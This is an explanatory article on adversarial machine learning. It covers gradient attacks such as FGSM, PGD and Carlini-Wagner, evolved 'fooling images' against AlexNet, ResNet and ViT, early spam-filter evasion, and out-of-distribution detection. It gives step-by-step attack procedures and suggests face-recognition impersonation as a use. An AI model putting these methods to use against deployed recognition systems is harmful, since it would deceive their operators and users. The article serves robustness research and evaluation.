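# Adversarial search for the weak points of trained classifiers, and generated images that fool recognition systems

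## Classifiers, failures and the idea of a second system that looks for them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category on a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Engineers give a neural network many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. The engineers then test the network on pictures they held back from training, and its accuracy is often very high. Researchers in adversarial machine learning test classifiers by building a second system, the attacker, that searches for inputs the classifier gets wrong. The search almost always succeeds against ordinary image classifiers, often with changes too small for a person to notice.

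### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The 224 × 224 images that many larger networks take have 150,528. In the notation of *SDM* (2026), a paper on attack methods, the classifier is a function *f* that turns *d* input numbers into *K* scores, one per category, and the predicted label is the category with the highest score.

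A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck become about 84%, 11% and 4%. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence. It is just another output of the network, and it depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that standard CIFAR-10 networks often have a confidence of 95% or more, while networks hardened against attack have 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly.

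The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, given the true label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true category. In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and 3.17 if it shows a truck. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and change the picture to raise the loss.

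The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's two highest scores tie. Two pictures on opposite sides of it get different labels, even if they are nearly identical.

### Average inputs and worst inputs

Test accuracy estimates how often a classifier will be right on new pictures drawn from the same source as the test pictures. An input that this source almost never produces has almost no effect on the estimate, even if it is very close to a picture in the test set.

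In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network to read handwritten digits with a test error of 1.64%. They then searched for the smallest changes that would make it fail. Changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same network. The failures therefore depend on the direction of the change, and testing with random noise will probably miss them. As a possible explanation, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such inputs are extremely improbable yet lie near virtually every test case, somewhat as rational numbers lie near every point on a line. They admitted that they did not know how often such inputs occur.

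Larger networks show the same gap. Salvatore and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker can alter each image slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded from early results of this kind that classifiers with excellent test scores are not learning the true concepts behind the labels. This inference is contested. The experiments directly show only that a classifier can have high average accuracy and still misclassify a slightly altered version of every test image.

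### The search as one problem

Almost every attack in this field is an attempt at the same problem. Take a picture *x* with true label *y*, and a set *A* of inputs that the attacker may use. Then:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) over all *x*′ in *A*, provided that the true label of *x*′ is still *y*.

Here *L* is the loss, or some other measure of the classifier's error. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, gives the common special case in which *x*′ is the original picture plus a small change δ. The general form also covers recoloured pictures and pictures that an image generator produces from nothing. Any such search has four parts, which can vary separately:

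- The space searched, meaning the set *A*. It may hold every picture within a small distance of a photograph, or everything a particular image generator can produce.
- The signal taken from the classifier. This ranges from the full gradient (how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel) down to the bare predicted label.
- The search method, which could be gradient steps, evolutionary trial and error, or a neural network trained to output attacks.
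- The check that the label still holds. If the attacker turns a cat into a dog and the classifier answers "dog", nothing has gone wrong.

The last part is the easiest to neglect, because a computer can evaluate *L* millions of times but cannot so easily determine what a person would call the picture. Most research avoids this difficulty with a perturbation budget, which limits the change so tightly that the true label presumably stays the same.

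The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value change by at most 8 steps. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, since values cannot go below zero. All 3,072 values in an image can change independently. With up to 17 options for each value, one picture can have roughly 10 to the power 3,780 permitted versions, most of which a person would find hard to tell apart from the original. The search method matters because there are too many versions to try them all.

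An L∞ budget limits the largest change to any single value. Other budgets limit the number of values changed (L0), the sum of the changes (L1) or their ordinary geometric length (L2). The size of the budget also varies with the target. For example, *VoteAlign* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, allows only 3/255.

### Aims, access and scores

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a targeted attack is at least as hard. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, explain that it is harder in practice because an untargeted attack only has to lower confidence in the right answer, while a targeted attack has to raise confidence in a specific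 wrong one. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, warn that older security papers use "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or set of samples.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes the current standard, in which the attacker also knows any defence but cannot change the training data or the weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only labels. Biggio and Roli add a "gray-box" class between the two, in which the attacker knows the type of classifier but not its weights. They also object to the idea of an attacker with no knowledge, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows roughly what it is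 for and that its inputs are pixels.

Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial system. Testers assume it anyway because they want to know how badly the system can fail, which is harder to find out with less information.

Two figures summarise the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Suppose a classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 test images, and an attack makes it misclassify 700 of those 950. The success rate is 700 out of 950, or 74%, counting only images the classifier got right before the attack, as *VoteAlign* does. The robust accuracy is 250 out of 1,000, or 25%. If an attack that runs longer makes it misclassify 40 more, robust accuracy drops to 21%, though the classifier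 has not changed.

Salvatore and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no successful change exists anywhere within the budget. A tester can only report that certain attacks failed to find one, so a measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound. The gap between measured and true robust accuracy has been large in practice. In 2020, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed battery of strong attacks, and ran it against 49 published defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), in all but one case the robust accuracy was lower than the defence's inventors had reported, and in eight cases it was more than 30 percentage points lower.

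Testing at a single budget also hides how accuracy changes at other budgets. An alternative is to look for the smallest change that causes an error on each image, which is how Szegedy and colleagues set up their search. Those minimum sizes can be used to plot the share of images still classified correctly as the budget grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that this curve should drive evaluations, since robust accuracy at 8/255 is only one point on it. The ranking of two classifiers can easily change along the curve, so the one that is more accurate on unaltered images may be less accurate under attack.

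### Generators, and a classifier that works with text

Three kinds of model recur in later work on attacks, and two of them produce images. One of these two is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained together. The generator turns a latent vector, a list of random numbers, into a picture, and the discriminator estimates whether a picture is a real photograph or was made by the generator.

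A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps, often guided by a written description.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Training on captioned pictures brings the vector for a picture close to the vector for its caption. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for every category and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's. Salvatore and colleagues found that natural images typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a vague matching phrase, while pure noise reaches about 0.25 with the same phrase.

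The word "adversarial" can lead readers to confuse training a generative adversarial network (GAN) with attacking a frozen classifier. During GAN training, both networks learn. Whenever the generator finds pictures that fool the discriminator, the next update to the discriminator's weights makes those pictures less likely to pass, and the generator has to find others. Training produces a good generator, and engineers usually discard the discriminator. In an attack on a frozen classifier, the target's weights stay fixed, so each failure is reproducible and the collected failures describe that particular classifier. Retraining the classifier on its failures makes both sides adapt again, as in GAN training.

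### From spam filters to photographs

Both arrangements predate GANs and come from efforts to block junk email. At a conference in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming described an attack on a spam filter that learns from its user's mail. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words added and, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), used the messages that got through to train an "evil" filter to identify the best words to add. Soon afterwards, Wittel and Wu tried a simpler version in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, adding common English words to a short spam message. With 100 added words, one filter accepted 943 of 1,000 variants as legitimate mail. A second filter accepted none, an early sign that an attack that fools one classifier may fail against another.

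In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the contest as a mathematical game between a filter and a spammer who is penalised for every alteration. An ordinary filter, tested on a collection with 481 spam messages, missed between 94 and 165 of them, depending on how heavily its settings penalised blocking real mail. Once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words per message, the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to counter exactly this spammer returned to the original level, though only on the generous assumption that each side knew the other's penalties. When both sides could keep adapting, the word-adding version of the game never settled. Words that had looked innocent became suspicious once spam was full of them, so the spammer dropped them, and they began to look innocent again.

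Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. The learner in the title is the attacker, who sends test messages, observes which ones the filter blocks, and tries to find the disguise that needs the fewest word changes. Depending on the filter and the word list, the median disguise took 10 to 34 word changes, and the median search took roughly 9,000 to 261,000 test messages. These figures exclude runs that never got started, which were 16% for one type of filter and 28% for the other.

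The filters in these two papers were mostly linear, meaning that each word added or subtracted a fixed amount of evidence. Many researchers hoped that more flexible classifiers would hold up better. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked such classifiers by following the gradient of the classifier's score. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. They searched only files they could reach by adding keywords, and they relied on the PDF format to keep the label correct, because it is easy to add to a PDF without breaking the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get past a linear detector almost every time. An attacker who had only a substitute detector, trained on 100 files, did nearly as well.

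Neural networks at first seemed much more resistant because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, which left the search without a slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards typical legitimate files, it got through far more often, so the networks' apparent strength had come from a weakness in the attack. The same term caused trouble in their demonstration on handwritten digits, where a "3" that had to pass for a "7" ended up looking like a mixture of the two. The fourth part of the search deals with whether such an image still counts as a "3".

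Later the same year, Szegedy and colleagues showed that networks could misclassify a photograph after changes a person could barely see. They found such an altered version for every network and every image they tried, and named the results "adversarial examples". In one set, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Many newcomers date the field from this work, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception, given the decade of research on spam and malware before it. Unlike the changes to these photographs, though, twenty words added to a spam message are obvious to anyone who reads it.

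## Searching along the classifier's gradient

Szegedy and colleagues found their altered photographs with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine that they had to run several times for each picture. Most later white-box attacks also use the gradient of the loss, but they use it more effectively or need less computation to obtain it.

### What the gradient gives an attacker

The gradient of the loss with respect to a picture gives, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. To increase the loss, an attacker raises the values whose rates are positive and lowers those whose rates are negative. Backpropagation, which engineers also use to train networks, computes all 3,072 rates for a CIFAR-10 image in one backward pass. Without it, an attacker would have to nudge each value separately and classify the picture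 again each time.

A linear model shows how much following the gradient helps. Suppose a model separates cats from dogs by multiplying each of 3,072 inputs by a weight and adding up the results. Each weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. One cat picture scores 1.5, so the model gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−1.5), or about 0.82.

With a budget of 8/255, the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. (This assumes that no input is already close to 0 or 1.) Changing one input lowers the score by 0.0314 × 0.02, or about 0.00063, which is negligible, but changing all 3,072 lowers it by 1.93. The score falls to −0.43, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.39, and the model classifies the image as "dog". A budget of 6.3/255 would have been enough to change the classification.

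If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each input's change by coin toss, most of the shifts cancel. The typical total is 0.00063 times the square root of 3,072, or about 0.035, which barely moves the probability from 0.82. To change the classifier's answer, the total would have to land more than 40 standard deviations from its average. This is why random noise did so little to the digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues tested. The advantage of aligned changes over random ones grows with the square root of the number of inputs, from a factor of 55 here to 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

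### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the general form of this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear model has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, a budget of ε can shift its score by ε*mn*, however small ε looks next to any single pixel. They proposed this as the reason adversarial examples exist at all, and they also turned it into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

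*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*))

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1 or −1. The attacker classifies the picture once, runs one backward pass, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Ignoring the sizes of the gradient's entries makes sense under an L∞ budget, which limits the change to each value separately.

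For a linear two-class model the method is exact, so no other change within the limit ε raises the loss more. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that with ε = 0.25, the error rate of one such model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, rose from 1.6% to 99%. This ε allows large changes to each pixel, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them.

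For a neural network, the method is an approximation, because the gradient describes the loss near the original picture and may point in a different direction a short distance away. In 2014 it was still good enough to make a neural network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images at the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also contains the field's best-known picture. GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The sign pattern for this photograph looks like coloured static, and the network labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. When Goodfellow and his co-authors added the pattern to the photograph at ε = 0.007, the network labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference from the original.

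The demonstration mattered historically because the method took so little computation. As evidence, it is limited to one photograph and one old network. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* also points out that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture, which people who reprint the example rarely mention. An attacker who could submit only ordinary image files could not have delivered the change.

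One step is also a weak attack when the goal is a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner tested the one-step attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), using the step size that worked best for each picture. It produced a randomly chosen wrong label 51% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 2% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. An iterated version, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99% on ImageNet.

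### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had proposed the iterated version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points and made it the standard test under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its update is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings any value that has left the budget back to its edge. An attack runs as follows:

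1. Start from the original picture plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then perhaps start again from different noise.

With a colour value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a random start might put the value at 125. If each step increases it, the value moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of this size to generate attacks during training. Ten steps can move a value by up to 20, enough to cross from one edge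 of the budget to the other.

On the linear cat-and-dog model, PGD would gain nothing over a single step, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Its advantage comes entirely from the curvature of the loss. Mądry and colleagues measured that advantage on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attack. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

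A search that follows the gradient could get stuck on a minor peak in the loss while a much higher one is nearby. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find significantly higher peaks than PGD does, though they conceded that isolated higher ones might exist.

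The conjecture has held up only loosely. Even in their own tests, using twenty restarts instead of one lowered a hardened digit classifier's accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so small differences in loss can decide whether an image is misclassified. Croce and Hein, who built AutoAttack, later compared PGD with their own variant, Auto-PGD, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). When PGD used a fixed step size, the loss soon levelled off. Auto-PGD uses the same kind of information but adjusts the step size as it runs, and it kept finding improvements.

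In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 clothing images for each of several small networks. The average loss curves looked alike for hardened networks with quite different robust accuracy, but the number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished them much better.

### A better objective: the Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD takes a budget as given and looks for the greatest loss within it. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, as Szegedy and colleagues had done, but they replaced the loss. In the version for L2 distance, their attack solves

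minimise ‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *c* · *g*(*x*′), where *g*(*x*′) = max(max over *i* ≠ *t* of *f*(*x*′)ᵢ − *f*(*x*′)ₜ, −κ).

The first term is the squared length of the change. The second, *g*, is the margin by which the highest score of any other category exceeds the score of the target category *t*. If the scores are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, and the target is "truck", the margin is 3. When the margin reaches zero, "truck" ties with the highest-scoring other category. The constant κ sets how far past zero the search goes. At κ = 0 the search stops as soon as the label changes, while a larger κ produces an image that the classifier mislabels with more confidence.

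If an attack stops at the boundary, another small change to the picture can easily switch its label again. Morimoto and colleagues based a repair method on this. They attack a suspect picture a second time and assume that the first new label is probably the original one.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven objectives on handwritten digits. For a randomly chosen target, the margin needed a smaller average L2 change than cross-entropy (3.47 versus 4.35). They traced the difference to the constant *c*, which weighs success against the size of the change. The gradient of the cross-entropy objective averaged about one millionth at the original picture and one half near the adversarial example. A *c* large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when it causes the search to follow any decrease in the objective and neglect the size of the change. The margin changes at a much steadier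 rate. Their program uses binary search to find the smallest *c* that still succeeds.

Carlini and Wagner also had to keep colour values between 0 and 1. Clipping the values after every step disrupts optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so they searched over a new variable *w* and set each colour value to ½(tanh(*w*) + 1), which always stays within that range. They then rounded the result to whole colour levels so that, unlike the altered panda, it was a valid image file. If rounding spoiled the attack, they repaired it one pixel at a time.

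The attack reached its target on every image they tried, even on networks with a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5% by making gradients vanish. For the L0 and L2 distances, its changes were two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier methods. The gain for L∞ was much less clear. On CIFAR-10, when the target was the wrong label that was easiest to reach, the iterated sign method needed slightly smaller changes than their attack (0.0078 against 0.0092). The margin is also not always a stronger objective than cross-entropy. When Mądry and colleagues used the margin in PGD, their hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy after thirty steps, one point more than after twenty steps with cross-entropy.

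Testers now combine these ideas in AutoAttack, which runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a rescaled margin, then adds two attacks of other types (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, allowing each one 2,000 passes through the network per image. It scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest changes that any of the attacks had found. Under an L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 97.5% and the fast gradient sign method 62.9%, and no top-ranked attack used a fixed step size.

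On ImageNet, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97%, while the original code scored 39.1%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and the library used the rescaled margin loss. Two people testing the same classifier with Auto-PGD could therefore reach very different conclusions about it.

### Where the search breaks down

All of these attacks need the classifier's weights, or at least a surrogate model whose gradients resemble the target's.

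Gradient-based attacks also need informative gradients, which an accurate, confident classifier may not provide. If the top score leads the runner-up by 20, softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about two in a billion. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks in proportion, until rounding error swamps it or reduces it to zero. Taking the gradient's sign does not help, because a zero gradient has no sign and rounding error can flip the sign of a tiny one. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify this as a main reason why PGD with cross-entropy makes classifiers look more robust than they are. They rescale the scores by the gap between the top two before computing the loss. The Carlini–Wagner margin avoids the problem because it uses no exponentials, but Yu and colleagues note that it ignores most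 of the scores, which may weaken the attack.

Some models have no useful gradient. A classifier built from decision trees gives the same output across a region of inputs, then changes abruptly at the region's edge. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that estimated the gradient of such a model by making small changes to the input. The estimates were close to zero, so their signs were effectively random, and the attack amounted to the random changes in the linear example. One warning sign of such a failure is a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones, since it should normally be weaker when the gradients are sound. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses this comparison as a check.

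The search also takes a lot of computation, because it starts afresh for every image. PGD with 20 steps and three restarts takes 60 gradient computations per image, or 600,000 for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives, they tried 20 values of *c* with 10,000 steps each, up to 200,000 gradient computations for a single attack. None of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image, which is practical for an attacker with one picture in mind but much less so for a developer who needs fresh attacks throughout training. An attack network avoids this repeated search by doing most of the computation once, in advance.

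The most serious limitation, for anyone trying to learn what is wrong with a classifier, is that a successful search returns one altered picture, and the alteration usually means nothing to a person. Even for the linear model of 3s and 7s, where the best attack is known exactly, Goodfellow and his colleagues found that people could not readily connect the pattern with either digit. A picture can also have many unrelated weak points, which makes them hard to describe. Mądry and colleagues found many peaks around one image, in directions almost at right angles to each other, about as unrelated as random directions would be. A tester who attacks 10,000 images gets a success rate and several thousand patterns that look like coloured static, and cannot tell from them which kinds of photograph the classifier is likely to get wrong.

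## Images that show nothing and are still recognised with confidence

The attacks described so far start from a photograph and keep it recognisable, so it still has a correct label. An attacker can also search all possible images, without starting from a photograph, for one that the classifier labels with high confidence. If people recognise nothing in that image, it is called a fooling image. None of the available labels is correct for it, so the classifier is wrong to assign any of them high confidence.

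### Evolving pictures against AlexNet

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It changes images at random, keeps those with the highest confidence and changes them again. Their main target was AlexNet, trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Instead of running 1,000 separate searches, they used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which runs them together:

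1. Keep an archive with one place per category, holding the image that has the highest confidence for that category so far.
2. Pick an image from the archive at random and mutate it.
3. Classify the new image, which gives a confidence for every category.
4. Wherever this confidence beats that of the archived image, put the new image in its place.
5. Repeat from step 2.

A mutated copy of the best "starfish" can therefore become the best "bagel".

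Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image. With direct encoding, an image is a list of 196,608 numbers, three for each of 256 × 256 pixels. The numbers start as random noise, and each initially has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation. The second encoding used a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Mutations change this network, so a single mutation can alter the whole picture. For example, passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell-shaped function makes the picture symmetrical, and passing it through a sine wave makes the picture repeat. Visitors to a website called PicBreeder had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures by picking the ones they liked. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that selecting pictures by AlexNet's confidence would also produce recognisable ones.

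After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the images evolved with compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs) was 88.11%. For directly encoded images, the median was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although in 45 categories this method produced images resembling static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs as 86.7% when its label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. A confidence threshold that rejected most of the CPPN images would therefore also have rejected about half of the photographs AlexNet labelled correctly.

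The CPPN patterns had some features of the objects they were classified as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that the network had learned local features more than the overall structure of objects. They judged by eye whether an image was recognisable, and they admit that some resemble their category once the viewer knows the label, so "unrecognisable" describes part of the collection only loosely.

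When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks, an evolutionary algorithm still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

### A simpler search against newer networks

The poor result for direct encoding suggested that ImageNet networks might at least resist plain noise. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, found that the search had mostly been too short. They repeated both experiments on AlexNet and on two later networks: ResNet-50, which is convolutional like AlexNet, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a set of 16 × 16 patches. They also proposed a much simpler attack, SPOOF:

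1. Choose a target category and start from a completely black image.
2. Pick a pixel at random, and one of its three colour values.
3. Replace that value with a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Classify the new image. If the confidence in the target category has risen, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the query budget runs out.

A query is one image submitted to the classifier. MAP-Elites searches for all categories at once, so Gupta and colleagues divided its total by 1,000. The original CPPN experiment, for instance, classified 400 images in each of 5,000 generations, which makes 2 million queries, or 2,000 per category. They ran each method with its original budget and again with 50,000 queries per category, the same as for SPOOF. The median confidences were:

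| Search | Queries per category | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct, original settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

On AlexNet, direct encoding rose from 25.89% to 99.91% with a longer search and a larger population. The network had seemed resistant to noise only because the attack was weak, much like the neural networks that Biggio and colleagues tested on PDF files. ViT-B/16 had little resistance even with the original search length and population size.

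SPOOF altered only 3.62% of the pixels for ViT-B/16 and 1.25% for ResNet-50, or roughly 1,800 and 630 of the 50,176 pixels in a picture. With 50,000 queries, it could not try even a third of the 150,528 colour values once. Helpful changes must be common, or such a crude search would have failed.

SPOOF's mean confidence was 99.41% on ViT-B/16 but only 79.53% on ResNet-50 and 75.42% on AlexNet, so the convolutional networks resisted it much better in a minority of categories, which the medians don't show. Starting from a white canvas slowed SPOOF modestly, and random noise was the hardest starting image, particularly against ResNet-50.

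### Adding a category for fooling images

To make AlexNet harder to fool, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new version on ImageNet plus an extra category of 9,000 images that had fooled the first one. When they evolved CPPN images against the new network, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the extra category. It had apparently learned what CPPN images look like, which is much easier than learning whether a picture contains an object. The method did not help on handwritten digits, where new fooling images still had a median confidence of 99.15% after 15 rounds of training.

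Gupta and colleagues tested a version that takes less computation, retraining only the final layer of each network on 12,000 fooling images. This clearly worked in one case, where the median confidence of extended direct encoding against ResNet-50 dropped from 79.51% to 2.60%. Against the same network, CPPN images did slightly better than before (60.05%), and direct encoding still reached 99.95% on ViT-B/16. SPOOF reached 99.72% on the retrained ResNet-50, but it used 150,000 queries per category, three times as many as before.

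Because the budget changed, SPOOF's final score does not measure how much harder retraining made the attack. Gupta and colleagues describe the effect as a delay. Retraining one layer is also a mild defence. On AlexNet it lowered the median for CPPN images only from 90.81% to 83.97%, a far smaller drop than Nguyen and colleagues got by training the whole network. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about thorough retraining, though it is good evidence against relying on retraining one layer.

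### What a confidence score measures

Softmax divides 100% among the listed categories, which do not include "none of these". With 1,000 categories, the top score must exceed the others by about 11.5 to give 99% confidence, if the others are all equal. Confidence depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. The formula does not measure whether the input resembles anything in the training data.

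Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given a picture, so training only has to put boundaries between the categories. The region on one side of a boundary may be much larger than the part that real pictures occupy, and an image deep inside it can get a confident label even if it looks like nothing recognisable. They suggested that a generative model, which also estimates how probable the picture itself is, would make it possible to discount the confidence for improbable pictures. In 2014 such models could not handle ImageNet, so this remained a hypothesis.

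CLIP, which compares pictures with written phrases, has a similar weakness. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger and Kun (2023) constructed images that each score highly for many unrelated phrases, although people see either nothing recognisable in them or something the phrases don't describe.

These particular images would surely never occur in use, since no camera will accidentally produce a black frame with 1,800 well-chosen coloured dots. SPOOF also does not show that a plain black frame gets a confident label, because it takes thousands of queries to turn the frame into an image that does.

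The objection is weaker if someone wants the system to fail. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that an intruder could show a noise pattern to a face-recognition camera, and bystanders would not recognise this as an attempt at impersonation. Freiberger and Kun suggested planting one image in a search engine so it comes up for many different queries. Neither group tried its attack on a deployed system.

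Even without an attacker, a classifier can receive more ordinary unfamiliar images, such as black frames from a broken camera or a user's photograph of an object it was not trained to recognise. *In or Out?* (2023) reports that some methods for catching unfamiliar images mostly pass a test with single-colour pictures but fail completely on black ones, and describes this weakness as very realistic in practice. Fooling images should worry an engineer who planned to catch such inputs by their low confidence, even if the system never receives a fooling image.

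### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

The standard defence is out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores how familiar an input looks, and if the score is too low, the system refuses to classify the input or asks a person. The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence as the score. An energy detector combines all the classifier's outputs before softmax, and a feature-distance detector measures how far the network's internal representation of a picture is from those of the training pictures.

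The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 50% for guessing.

Detectors do moderately well on ordinary unfamiliar photographs. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) compared 15 existing detectors on ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, the best of them, SCALE, had an AUROC of 88.94%, compared with 80.63% for plain confidence. A confidence threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images on that network would also reject about 59% of the familiar ones. SCALE's AUROC was only 66.97% on ViT-B/16, so a detector that works on one network may be poor on another.

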